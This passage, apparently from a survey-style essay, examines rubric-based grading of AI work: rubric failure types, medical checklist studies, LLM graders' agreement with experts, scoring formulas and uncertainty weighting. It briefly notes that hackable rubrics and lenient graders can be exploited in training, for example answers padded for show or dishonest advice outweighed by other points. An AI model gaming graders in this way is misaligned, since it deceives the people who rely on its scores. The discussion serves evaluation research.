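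Repetition can also be hard to see. In the buyout task, the first criterion is about the investors' annual return and the second is about how many times over they get their money back. Because the investors pay in once and take their money out once, either figure determines the other. An investment that grows by 29.79% a year for four years reaches 2.84 times its original size, which is the answer in the second criterion. A model that gets one right will almost certainly get both. A model could also fail all ten criteria because of one early slip in the spreadsheet, and its score would be the same as if it had made ten separate errors.

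Gaps in a rubric are harder to find than repetition. *Rubricon* looks for them by having one model write an answer that satisfies every criterion and a second model, which isn't shown the rubric, list what the answer lacks.

Trying to close every gap leads to very long rubrics, and splitting criteria more finely makes repetition more likely. *Rubricon* recommends using the fewest criteria that still separate good answers from bad ones, because each extra criterion adds grading errors and work for human reviewers. A short list seems the better default, as long as someone has looked for gaps first.

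### Eight ways in which rubrics fail

Qi and colleagues, most of them at the data company Snorkel AI, studied which of these problems occur in existing rubrics. Three experts examined 85 rubrics, 17 from each of five collections. Two of the collections contained rubrics written or edited by people with expertise, and the other three contained rubrics generated by language models. In the first round, the three experts wrote down the problems they found, and GPT-5.2 turned their comments into a draft list of kinds of failure. In three more rounds, the experts applied the list to new rubrics, noted what it missed and revised it. They stopped when new rubrics revealed no new kinds of failure.

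The table gives the eight failures on the final list, with a simplified version of Qi and colleagues' example of each. The last column shows how often two of the experts agreed on whether a rubric had the failure.

| Failure | Example | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective: relies on undefined words of judgement | A summary must be "clear and sufficiently detailed" | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic: combines several requirements | One 10-point item for a summary that is clear, accurate, concise and engaging | 86.7% |
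| Ungrounded: omits facts needed for checking | The totals of 30 invoices must be correct, but the rubric doesn't give them | 86.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid: tests the wrong thing, or is too strict | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations | 80.0% |
| Missing criteria: ignores a requirement of the task | The task asks for a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar | 86.7% |
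| Hackable: gives full marks for quantity or show | Ten pros and ten cons, with no check that they are relevant | 93.3% |
| Low signal: scores good and bad answers alike | A database query must be "helpful" and have a suitable tone | 93.3% |
| Redundant: rewards the same thing repeatedly | Separate points for clear writing, clarity and being easy to understand | 86.7% |

The experts agreed 87% of the time on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. That is reasonable for judgements of this kind, but they measured it in the final round, which covered only ten rubrics. They agreed least about rubrics that were misaligned or rigid, because they disagreed about how strict is too strict.

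Six of the eight failures break one of PRBench's rules more or less directly, all except the hackable and low-signal rubrics. "Lists at least ten pros" is binary, objective, self-contained and atomic, but it rewards a list of ten irrelevant pros. So an author can follow the rules for individual criteria and still write a rubric that is easy to game.

Experts and models tended to make different mistakes when writing rubrics. Human-written rubrics were more often misaligned or rigid (63.2% compared with 20.0%), while machine-written ones were more often subjective (86.7% compared with 52.6%) and non-atomic (60.0% compared with 26.3%). Four machine-written rubrics were hackable, and no human-written ones were. The percentages correspond to about 19 human-written and 30 machine-written rubrics, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

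This pattern fits the drawback of self-contained criteria. An expert who knows the answer writes it into the criterion, which sometimes excludes other good answers. A model tends to write a criterion so vague that almost any answer could meet it. Vagueness may be the more serious fault, because in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, human-written rubrics identified the better of two answers far more reliably than the rubrics models wrote themselves, despite the human rubrics' rigidity.

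The number of failures in a rubric seems to be only a weak guide to whether it will mislead a grader in a particular case. Two of the machine-generated collections included people's preferences between answers. In those collections, rubrics had an average of 3.66 failures where the grader using them disagreed with people, compared with 3.15 where they agreed. The correlation between failures and disagreement was only 0.16.

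Qi and colleagues also tested whether models could find the failures automatically. They measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are right. The best result was 0.925, for subjective rubrics. But 35 of the 50 test rubrics were subjective, so a detector that flagged all 50 would have scored 0.82. For hackable rubrics, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored zero.

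A model failed to flag one rubric as hackable. The rubric, for a question about saving contacts from a file to a database, rewarded step-by-step guidance and explanations suitable for beginners but never required the code to work. The model's assessment mentioned that the rubric was subjective and lacked some criteria, but not that a polished answer with broken code could score well.

### Checklists and overall ratings in medical examinations

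Medical educators have argued for decades about whether a list of yes-or-no items can capture expertise. Their trainees often take an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), moving between timed stations and doing a task at each, such as interviewing a patient. An examiner marks each trainee with a checklist, an overall rating or both.

Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with overall ratings by having 53 surgery residents perform simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations. Two surgeons marked each station. One filled in a checklist for the procedure and then gave overall ratings, while the other gave only overall ratings. The overall ratings were more consistent from station to station than the checklist scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their reliability was 0.89 from the surgeons who also used the checklist and 0.85 from those who didn't, compared with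 0.79 for the checklist itself.

The researchers then measured how well each score predicted a resident's level of training. Checklist scores alone accounted for 58% of the variation. Adding the same surgeon's overall ratings raised this to 71%, so the surgeons were seeing signs of skill that the checklist didn't record. Filling in the checklist first didn't improve the ratings.

Other studies have had mixed results. Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996) assessed 39 students with detailed checklists and 57 with one overall rating per station, and found the two methods equally reliable. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (2014) found a correlation of only 0.19 between checklist scores and overall ratings across 144 assessments. Only the overall ratings were significantly related to scores on a knowledge test.

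The strongest criticism came from Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. The claim in the title became widely accepted, but according to Wood and Pugh (2019), it rests mainly on a study with two stations, both in psychiatry. They tested it on 27 stations from three sittings of an examination for internal medicine residents in their first four years of training. Overall ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station. Both rose equally at 13 stations.

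Homer and colleagues cite a review of 45 studies that also found the evidence for checklists stronger than earlier work had suggested. In that review, two examiners agreed about equally well whether they used checklists or overall ratings, but overall ratings were still more consistent across stations. The early criticism of checklists therefore seems overstated as a general rule, though it may hold better in fields like psychiatry, where much of the skill is deciding what to ask next.

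Checklists that reward thoroughness can penalize an expert who goes straight to the right question. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research on physical examinations in which shorter lists, limited to items that help tell competing diagnoses apart, produced scores that generalized better than scores from lists that covered everything. *Rubricon* applies a similar idea to AI work by favouring criteria that a strong model's answers meet more often than a weak model's.

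These studies can't settle how to grade AI work, because in most of them a trained clinician did the marking, whether with yes-or-no items or an overall rating. An experienced surgeon's overall rating draws on years of operating, which a language model's does not. The medical evidence does suggest that good yes-or-no items can track expertise fairly well, but that they still miss some of what an expert sees.

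A study by McIlroy and colleagues, cited in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Ahmed Mahmoud, 2023), offers an early sign of how people respond to a checklist. The students knew how examiners would mark them, and those who expected a checklist did better on the checklist and worse when examiners rated broader areas of skill.

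## How a model grades each criterion and how the verdicts become a score

A clinician fills in the checklist in a medical examination, but in AI work a language model usually does it because people couldn't keep up with the number of verdicts. To compare 20 models on PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues tested each model three times against all 19,356 criteria, which required more than a million verdicts.

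### What goes into a grading call

In APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of tasks in a simulated office, Vidgen and colleagues grade each criterion in a separate call to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each call includes the task, the finished work, a log of what the tested model changed in the project's files, and the criterion. The grader answers "met" or "not met" and adds a short explanation. Eight models each attempted the 480 tasks eight times, so the comparison required about 125,000 verdicts.

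The grader, Gemini 3 Flash, doesn't see the steps a model took to produce its work. This makes it harder for Gemini 3 Flash to favour itself, which was a concern because it was also one of the eight models being graded. In a small check, it wrongly gave itself credit on one criterion out of 84, about the same rate as for other models.

In 58 of the tasks, the model has to create or edit a file, such as a spreadsheet. Before grading, a second model finds the message or file that the criterion is about, and a program extracts the file's contents. The grader can't judge anything lost in this step.

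That is a serious limitation for some kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, to a standard a client would accept. AI judges rated GPT-5.5's work almost three times as high as human evaluators did, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model of the building was flawed. A judge would have to open the model in the right software to notice the flaws. These judges gave an overall opinion and didn't use a rubric, but a judge grading a criterion about the building's geometry would have the same problem.

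Even a simple criterion can require the grader to make a decision. Suppose a criterion requires a lease memo to give the fee for leaving early as $18,000, and the memo says the fee might be $15,000, $18,000 or $21,000. The memo includes the right figure, but the client can't tell which of the three it is. In *Introducing APEX–Agents 1.1*, Mercor (2026) calls this scattergunning and describes a new grader that gives such answers no credit on the criterion. The team labelled 1,407 criteria by hand to tune and test the grader.

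A grader's explanation helps people check its verdict, especially when the explanation cites the passage that decided the verdict. But it is not a reliable record of how the grader reached its decision. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) warn in *Autorubric* that a model's explanation is a justification after the fact and can't replace human review.

### One call per criterion or one for the whole rubric

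A grader could instead receive the whole rubric and return every verdict at once. This takes less compute because the model reads the work only once, but one verdict may influence another. A memo that gets the notice period right looks competent, so the grader may then grade its vague answer about the fee leniently. Psychologists call this a halo effect.

Autorubric, an open-source program for grading with rubrics, makes a separate model call for each criterion to avoid this. It can also use several graders, so grading one memo on ten criteria with three graders takes 30 calls.

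The program can also show the grader worked examples, which are answers with the correct verdicts attached. It picks a balanced mix of "met" and "not met" to avoid biasing the grader toward one verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this on students' answers to four university chemistry questions, which people had already graded against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human verdict 78.0% of the time without examples and 80.7% with five. Out of 819 verdicts, the examples corrected 54 and made 32 correct ones wrong. A much smaller language model that earlier researchers had trained for this grading task reached 86.8%, so examples are a weak substitute for training on graded work.

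Using several graders helped even less. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on 80 of a set of 100 artificial chatbot conversations, with six criteria each, most of them rated on a scale. Running Gemini 3 Flash three or five times and combining the results raised its accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points, while doing the same with GPT-5.4-nano lowered its accuracy by 2 to 4 points. A majority vote among three different models was right 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Gemini 3 Flash alone, presumably because the other two models were weaker and sometimes outvoted it. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so differences of a point or two may be noise. Still, it makes sense that repetition does little, since it can remove a grader's random slips but not a consistent tendency to be too generous.

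The choice of grader matters much more. ResearcherBench has 65 questions about AI research and 931 weighted criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade the reports that three AI research systems wrote to answer the questions. The last column gives the scores from the benchmark's original study, which used an older grader.

| System that wrote the reports | Graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Graded by Gemini 3 Flash | Graded by Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
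|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 69.2% | 81.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 62.0% | 77.1% | 70.3% |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% | 44.1% |

OpenAI's system scored 15 points higher when Gemini 3 Flash graded the same reports with the same rubrics than when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Its rank also changed with the grader, and it came first under the oldest one by only a point. The two newer graders disagreed on 21.5% of verdicts overall and on 27.9% of those about critical analysis. A rubric benchmark score therefore means little without the grader's name, and comparing scores from different graders is unsafe.

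### How closely graders agree with experts

To check a grader's accuracy, researchers have experts mark some of the same criteria. Vidgen and colleagues took 60 of their tasks, with 249 criteria in total, and collected three models' answers to each task. Experts marked every answer against its task's criteria, giving 747 verdicts, without seeing the grader's. The grader agreed with the experts on 736 of them, or 98.5%. It wrongly gave credit seven times and wrongly withheld it four times.

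Simple percent agreement can make a grader look better than it is. The experts had marked 71.6% of the criteria as not met, so a grader that answered "not met" every time would have agreed with them on 71.6% of the criteria.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the share of verdicts on which two graders agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

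Chance here means that each grader keeps its own overall rate of "met" verdicts but assigns them at random. In APEX-Agents, the experts marked 28.4% of criteria as met and the grader marked 28.8%. Two graders assigning verdicts at random at those rates would agree on "met" about 8% of the time and on "not met" about 51%, so *c* is 0.59. With *p* at 0.985, kappa is 0.96.

Akyürek and colleagues got much lower figures for PRBench, their benchmark of legal and financial questions. Two experts and three language models graded GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. The table gives each grading model's average agreement with the two experts, and the experts' agreement with each other. Macro F1, another measure of agreement, gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts however common each is.

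| Grader | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

If half of the verdicts were "met", a kappa of 0.60 would mean agreement on 80% of them. The two better models agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did, slightly better by kappa and slightly worse by macro F1. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as their grader because it cost less.

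APEX-Agents' 98.5% and PRBench's 0.60 are on different scales. Converting the first to a kappa gives 0.96, but this doesn't show that APEX-Agents has a far better grader, because the two checks tested different things. APEX-Agents has about four criteria per task, all of them essential, and many require a particular figure. PRBench has 10 to 30, including some that require more judgement, such as whether an answer "explains the concept of a collateral upgrade". The experts themselves often disagreed about PRBench's criteria, and no grader can agree closely with two people who disagree with each other. The APEX-Agents paper doesn't report how often its experts would have agreed with one another.

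HealthBench reports a similar check against physicians. Akyürek and colleagues note that their macro F1 scores are higher than HealthBench's, both between models and experts and between experts. Medical conversations may be harder to grade consistently.

A grader that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other isn't necessarily as good as an expert. Two experts might disagree in both directions, so that their differences mostly cancel out over a whole benchmark, while a lenient grader could disagree just as often but always in the model's favour. Kappa doesn't distinguish these cases. On the artificial chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash gave scores that were 0.17 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It still ranked the answers well, so such leniency distorts the scores more than it distorts comparisons between models. Training can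 also exploit these errors.

### When splitting a rubric helps

The strongest evidence against separate verdicts is RAND's study, in which a single score for the whole rubric was usually closest to the experts' scores. This result counts less against expert-written rubrics than it seems to, because the study split rubrics in two quite different ways.

For the essays and the harmful-answer test, Dev and colleagues started with a scoring guide that describes each possible mark. A language model broke the guide into criteria and subcriteria, and a program tuned their weights on artificial examples. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the average error barely changed on the essays, from 13.4% to 13.6% of the scale, but rose from 9.8% to 23.5% on the harmful-answer test. However, no expert wrote these criteria. The experts had also given each essay one overall mark from 1 to 6, which gives an advantage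 to a grader that does the same.

On the two biology tests, the grader made a separate call for each item and added up the yes-or-no results, which is much closer to how rubric benchmarks work. One test had 48 written answers, each with its own list of 1 to 22 items. In the other, AI agents tried to order DNA through a supplier's software, and experts scored their attempts from 0 to 6. The table gives the average distance from the experts' score as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

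| Grader | Written answers, one score | Written answers, item by item | DNA orders, one score | DNA orders, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |

On the written answers, grading item by item helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to track many criteria at once. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance, though the gain for Claude 3.5 Haiku is large. On the DNA orders, every model did better with a single score.

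Grading each criterion in a separate call seems most useful when the grader is a small model and the rubric is a long list of definite items. A stronger grader can probably handle the whole list in one call. The study doesn't show whether that grader should return a separate verdict for each item, because the single-call method produced only an overall score. The two methods differed in both the number of calls and the kind of judgement. A developer who wants separate verdicts might get most of the benefit by asking for all of them in one call.

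The other two methods used software to rewrite the grader's instructions, which often made grading worse. In one, a model expanded the rubric with detailed rules and examples, and GPT-4.1's error on the harmful-answer test rose from 9.8% to 43.6%.

Three administrative assistants, who weren't experts, graded 47 of the essays and were off by 15.9% of the scale on average. GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the simple method, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

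### Testing graders with damaged answers

Experts' verdicts are expensive, so some researchers check grading without them. They take an answer that already has a score, make a change whose effect on quality is obvious, and grade the answer again.

In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged answers to questions from HealthBench and from WildBench, a benchmark of general questions from real users. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted parts at random, or added irrelevant text. Reversing meanings lowered scores sharply, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect, and they often had to use it to alter more than 35% of an answer's sentences before the score fell by a quarter.

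The result for irrelevant text is probably due more to the rubrics than to the graders. If a medical answer recommends calling an ambulance and then discusses the history of ambulances, it still meets the criterion about calling one, and the grader is right to mark it as met. The rubric would need a criterion on relevance to lower the score, and graders may find such a criterion harder to apply. Rao and Callison-Burch report that on the chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash recognized 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

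A grader should also ignore changes that don't matter. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested this by adding typos and unimportant words to students' answers, rephrasing sentences, and replacing words with synonyms. Rephrasing made little difference. Typos and extra words made the grading less accurate, and synonyms reduced accuracy the most. Some of the errors with synonyms weren't the grader's fault, because a program chose the synonyms automatically and some changed the meaning or broke the grammar. Tests like these take little effort and are worth running, but someone has to check that the changes don't affect what grade the answer deserves.

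### Adding up the verdicts

Once the grader has marked every criterion, a formula turns the verdicts into a score. Let *w* be a criterion's weight, and let *v* be 1 if the work meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The usual formula for one piece of work is

score = (sum of *w* × *v* over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

PRBench uses this formula with weights from −10 to 10, so work loses points when it meets a criterion that describes a fault. The highest possible score is 1, for work that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative criteria.

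An invented example is a memo for the firm that has paid a designer as a contractor for two years and may owe payroll tax.

| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The memo says that the tax authority may treat the designer as an employee | 8 | Met |
| The memo estimates the unpaid tax at $24,000 (accept $23,000 to $25,000) | 6 | Met |
| The memo recommends at least one way to reduce the risk, such as moving the designer onto the payroll | 4 | Met |
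| The memo gives the firm's control over the designer's hours as a reason for the risk | 2 | Not met |
| The memo advises the firm to backdate a new contract | −5 | Met |

The positive weights add up to 20. The memo earns 8 + 6 + 4 = 18 points and loses 5 for the advice about backdating, which leaves 13. Its score is 13/20, or 65%.

A memo can score below zero. If another memo met none of the positive criteria and also advised backdating, it would get −5/20, or −25%. Autorubric limits every score to between 0 and 1, so the second memo gets 0 and the two memos average 32.5%. PRBench keeps the negative score and limits only the average over all tasks, so the two memos average 20%. Under PRBench's method, a harmful answer can score lower than a blank one, which seems right when the advice could get a client into legal trouble.

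The formula has an odd weakness, which is that rewording a criterion can change the score. The author of this rubric could replace the last row with "The memo does not advise the firm to backdate a new contract" and give it a weight of +5. The same memo would then earn 18 points out of 25, or 72%. Akyürek and colleagues offer a second formula that removes the difference. If *P* is the sum of the positive weights and *N* the sum of the negative ones, then

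adjusted score = (points earned − *N*) / (*P* − *N*)

For the original rubric, the adjusted score is (13 + 5) / (20 + 5), which is also 72%. Its disadvantage is that a blank page now gets 5/25, or 20%, for avoiding the bad advice. Akyürek and colleagues use the adjusted score mainly to compare categories of criteria, some of which contain only faults for certain tasks.

### Arranging criteria in a tree

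A plain sum also makes a topic count for more when it has more criteria. Suppose a rubric has two criteria on the tax risk and ten on the firm's options, all with the same weight. A memo that meets both criteria on risk but only three on the options gets 5/12, or 42%, even if the rubric's author thinks the risk matters more.

Some rubrics avoid this by grouping criteria into a tree. Each branch gets a share of the total, and the criteria under it divide that share between them. If the branch on risk counts for 60% and the branch on options for 40%, the same memo scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72%. The author can then add ten more criteria on the options without making the options matter more. OpenAI's PaperBench, which tests whether models can reproduce published AI research, uses a tree of criteria. The criteria that Dev and colleagues had a model generate for the essays also formed a tree,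 so this structure doesn't guarantee accurate grading. It only helps keep the weights close to what the author intended.

### Partial credit or the whole task

In all these formulas, meeting one criterion can make up for failing another. The memo on the designer scores 65% despite advising the firm to do something dishonest, because it gets so much else right. During training, a model can learn to take advantage of this.

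All-or-nothing scoring removes that possibility by giving a piece of work 1 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 otherwise. The memo correctly gets 0, but it would also get 0 without the advice about backdating, because it still doesn't mention the designer's hours. Additive scoring would give that improved memo 90%. All-or-nothing scoring therefore treats a small omission and a dangerous recommendation alike, unless the rubric's author leaves out the small points.

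Vidgen and colleagues did leave them out of APEX-Agents, so a task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion. The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 is similarly strict. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), work has to meet every requirement of a detailed brief, and one material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the result on the benchmark's main measure to zero. Other benchmarks set a lower pass mark, such as 70% in LifeSciBench.

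The choice between the two rules makes a large difference to the headline result. These are some of the APEX-Agents scores from January 2026.

| Model | Average share of criteria met | Tasks complete |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 18.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% | 4.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 11.5% | 4.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash met about two fifths of the criteria but finished only a quarter of the tasks. The share of criteria met includes partial progress, but a client who needs the whole job done would care about the share of tasks finished.

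The gap would have been much wider if Gemini 3 Flash's results on each criterion had been independent. With a 39.5% chance of meeting every criterion, it would then complete a task with four criteria only 2.4% of the time. Instead, it tended to get a task entirely right or largely wrong, probably because criteria in one task often depend on the same reading of the files or the same calculation.

All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the grader's mistakes. In the check against experts, the APEX-Agents grader wrongly withheld credit on 1.9% of the criteria that the experts considered met. If such mistakes are independent, a perfect answer has about a 7% chance of failing a task with four criteria, and about a 28% chance with 17, a typical number for PRBench's legal tasks. These estimates rest on only four mistakes and may be too pessimistic, because the same grader marked every criterion correctly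 on the experts' 480 reference answers. Still, a benchmark that uses this rule needs short rubrics and a very accurate grader.

Models have improved a lot on APEX-Agents since January. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* explains that the leaderboard now ranks models by the average share of criteria met instead of the share of tasks completed. On the current measure, the January score to compare with 82.4% is 39.5%, rather than the 24.0% for tasks completed. The comparison is still rough because the September 2026 version has harder tasks and a stricter grader. Both changes should have lowered scores, so the real improvement may be larger than the difference in scores.

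### Scoring uncertain verdicts

None of the formulas so far accounts for the grader's confidence in each verdict. Researchers have proposed several ways to include it.

The simplest option is to let the grader decline to answer. Autorubric has a "cannot assess" verdict for cases where the work doesn't contain enough information. The user chooses whether the program then leaves the criterion out, gives it zero, gives it partial credit or counts it as failed. This choice can matter as much as the verdict would have. Suppose the memo on the designer drops its advice about backdating and puts its tax estimate in an attachment that the grader can't open. Leaving out the 6-point criterion for the tax estimate gives 12/14, or 86%. Giving it zero makes the score 12/20, or 60%, and half credit makes it 75%. Rao and Callison-Burch left such criteria out in most of their tests. That is fair when the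 grading software is at fault, but too lenient when the memo itself is unclear.

Another option is to grade the same work several times and trust the result only when the gradings agree. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* does this for students' answers, with a threshold for how much agreement is enough. A higher threshold sets more answers aside. An expert can then grade those, which is a sensible use of their time in measurement but impractical in training, where there are far too many answers.

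Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, keep every verdict but give the doubtful ones less weight. They run the grader on each criterion six times, using prompts that differ only in wording. If all six verdicts agree, the grader's confidence is probably high. If they split four to two, the grader is uncertain. They then take the majority verdict and weight it by how strongly the six agree.

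To turn a split into a weight, they first run the same procedure on about 2,000 criteria whose correct verdicts they already know. For each one, they measure how far the average of the six verdicts was from the right answer. A unanimous correct result is 0 away, and a four-to-two correct result is a third away. The weight of a new verdict is then

weight = (1 + number of known cases at least as far off) / (1 + number of known cases)

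The method measures how far off a new verdict is by the distance between the average of its six results and the majority verdict. A unanimous verdict is 0 away, so every known case is at least as far off and the weight is 1. A four-to-two verdict is a third away. If 200 of 2,000 known cases were at least that far off, its weight would be 201/2,001, or about 0.1. The weights in a rubric are then rescaled to add up to 1. The method mathematically guarantees that the chance that a verdict is correct and also receives a weight of 0.1 or less is at most 10%, and likewise for any other threshold. This guarantee holds only if the new criteria resemble the known ones.

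Pan and colleagues tested the weights by having graders choose the better answer in five sets of answer pairs where the preferred answer was already known. Their method beat equal weights with all three graders in their main comparison. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the grader, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.2% on RubricBench and from 63.3% to 69.8% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Taking the majority of the six verdicts while keeping the weights equal gave 77.9% and 64.5%, so most of the gain came from the weights.

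The method couldn't make up for a poor rubric. When Pan and colleagues replaced RubricBench's human-written rubrics with model-written ones, the same grader's accuracy dropped to 50.1% with equal weights and 51.5% with their weights, hardly better than guessing.

The gains were larger in training. Pan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 3 8B, on 2,000 prompts, once with equal weights and once with their own. Compared with equal weights, theirs raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general questions, from 61.9% to 76.5%, and its score on GPQA-Diamond from 55.1% to 65.7%. Another small model, GLM 4 9B, gained even more, 18.7 points on Arena-Hard and 16.7 on GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond results are especially encouraging because a lenient grader can't inflate a multiple-choice score.

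All these comparisons are with equal weights, not with weights chosen by an expert. The method gives high weights to criteria that the grader finds easy to judge, and these often aren't the ones an expert would consider important. For example, a grader will be more sure whether a memo has a heading than whether its advice is sound. Multiplying the expert's weight by the method's weight might be a reasonable compromise, but Pan and colleagues don't test it. Their method also needs six calls for each criterion, and its guarantee weakens in training as the model's answers drift away from the known cases. Because the method detects only doubt, a wrong verdict keeps its full weight if the grader gives it for all six wordings.

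## What criterion-by-criterion results reveal and what they hide

The total score discards most of what the grader recorded, whatever formula combines the verdicts. The separate verdicts let a reader see why a piece of work got its score and dispute one verdict without rejecting the rest. Developers can also group criteria across many tasks to find where a model is weak. A single overall mark or a win rate offers little of this. But readers can easily infer more from a list of verdicts than it supports.

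### Seeing why work got its score

The invented memo on the designer scored 65%, but only the verdicts on individual criteria show that it advised the firm to backdate a contract. A win rate explains even less than an overall score. GDPval's figures show how often a model's work won or tied, but not what was wrong with the work that lost. Akyürek and colleagues call rankings based on preferences "coarse and difficult to interpret".

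Seeing the verdict on each criterion matters most when very different work can get the same score, because the verdicts show how the work differs. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark of 101 research questions with 2,593 human-written criteria, some mandatory and some optional. They point out that a score of 60% might mean dangerous gaps in the core of an answer, or a solid answer that lacks polish.

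A judgement can be accurate without an explanation. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon report on AI judges that choose the better of two pieces of children's writing. The AI judges agreed with human judges 82% to 83% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other about 85% of the time. Christodoulou and Wheadon work for a company that sells this kind of grading, so they have an interest in the result, but they make the fair point that human markers may be no better than AI at explaining their decisions.

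### Disputing one verdict

When a student or developer wants to challenge a result, a rubric lets them point to the verdict that seems wrong. *Comparative Judgement*, by the English exam board AQA, warns that students might struggle to appeal against a mark based on comparing pairs of essays, because it is often hard to work out why the judges chose as they did. *Rendering transparency to ranking in educational assessment via Bayesian comparative judgement* (Gray, Lindsay and colleagues, 2026) notes similar criticism of the method when the stakes are high.

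Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) give an example in *ProfBench*, a benchmark of 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. One chemistry criterion requires an answer to identify "the mechanism of the ylide formation as SN2 substitution", where the ylide is a reactive compound needed for a later step. One answer said that SN2 substitution produced a salt, which a strong base then turned into the ylide. The grader marked the criterion as not met because the second step isn't a substitution. The human expert disagreed, and Wang and colleagues consider the grader wrong.

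The grader's reading matches the usual textbook account, so the criterion may need fixing. Either way, an outsider can follow the argument, and settling it changes only one verdict. ProfBench's chemistry tasks have 26 criteria on average, so the score would typically move by about 4 points. If the grader had given only an overall score, such as 7 out of 10, nobody would have known about the disagreement.

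Developers can also use disputed verdicts to improve the rubric. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends measuring how often a grader wrongly gives or withholds credit on each criterion. These error rates show developers which criteria to rewrite. A single reliability figure for the whole rubric can't show that, and it depends partly on which answers the grader happened to mark.

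### Finding where a model is weak

PRBench produces too many verdicts to read one by one, so Akyürek and colleagues sorted its criteria into seven categories for finance and eight for law. In law, "legal accuracy" covers whether an answer states the right law correctly, "application of law to the facts" covers what the law means for the client, and "procedural correctness" covers matters such as deadlines and required documents. Other categories include practical usefulness and how well an answer handles missing information.

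In the late-2025 results, GPT-5 had the highest scores for legal and financial accuracy, practical usefulness and handling uncertainty. It beat Grok 4 Fast Reasoning by more than 10% on procedural correctness, but Grok led by a large margin on disclosing legal risks and ethical limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't among the top four models overall but did very well at following instructions. A law firm could use these separate scores, since its lawyers can easily add a missing disclaimer but may not notice a wrong filing deadline.

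These categories are still broad. Legal accuracy, for example, covers both child custody and company mergers. Akyürek and colleagues therefore identified the ability each criterion required and merged similar abilities into larger and larger clusters. One branch of the resulting tree narrows from risk and regulatory disclosure to compliance with domestic and international law, and then to rules against tax avoidance.

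The models' scores differed much more within individual clusters than overall. In a legal cluster on corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. In a finance cluster on international corporate tax, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.34 and the best model scored 0.76.

The exact size of these gaps is uncertain. The researchers were looking for clusters where a model did unusually badly, and the most extreme results from a large search are usually partly due to chance. They also don't report how many criteria each score is based on. A fourfold difference is probably too large to be chance alone, but anyone choosing a model for tax work should test it on new tax questions. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

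### What kinds of criteria models fail

Sharma and colleagues used six categories to evaluate three "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports. Google's scored highest, at 67.7%. Two of the categories, implicit requirements and synthesis, accounted for 45% to 50% of the failures. Implicit requirements are points a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Synthesis means connecting information from several sources instead of listing it.

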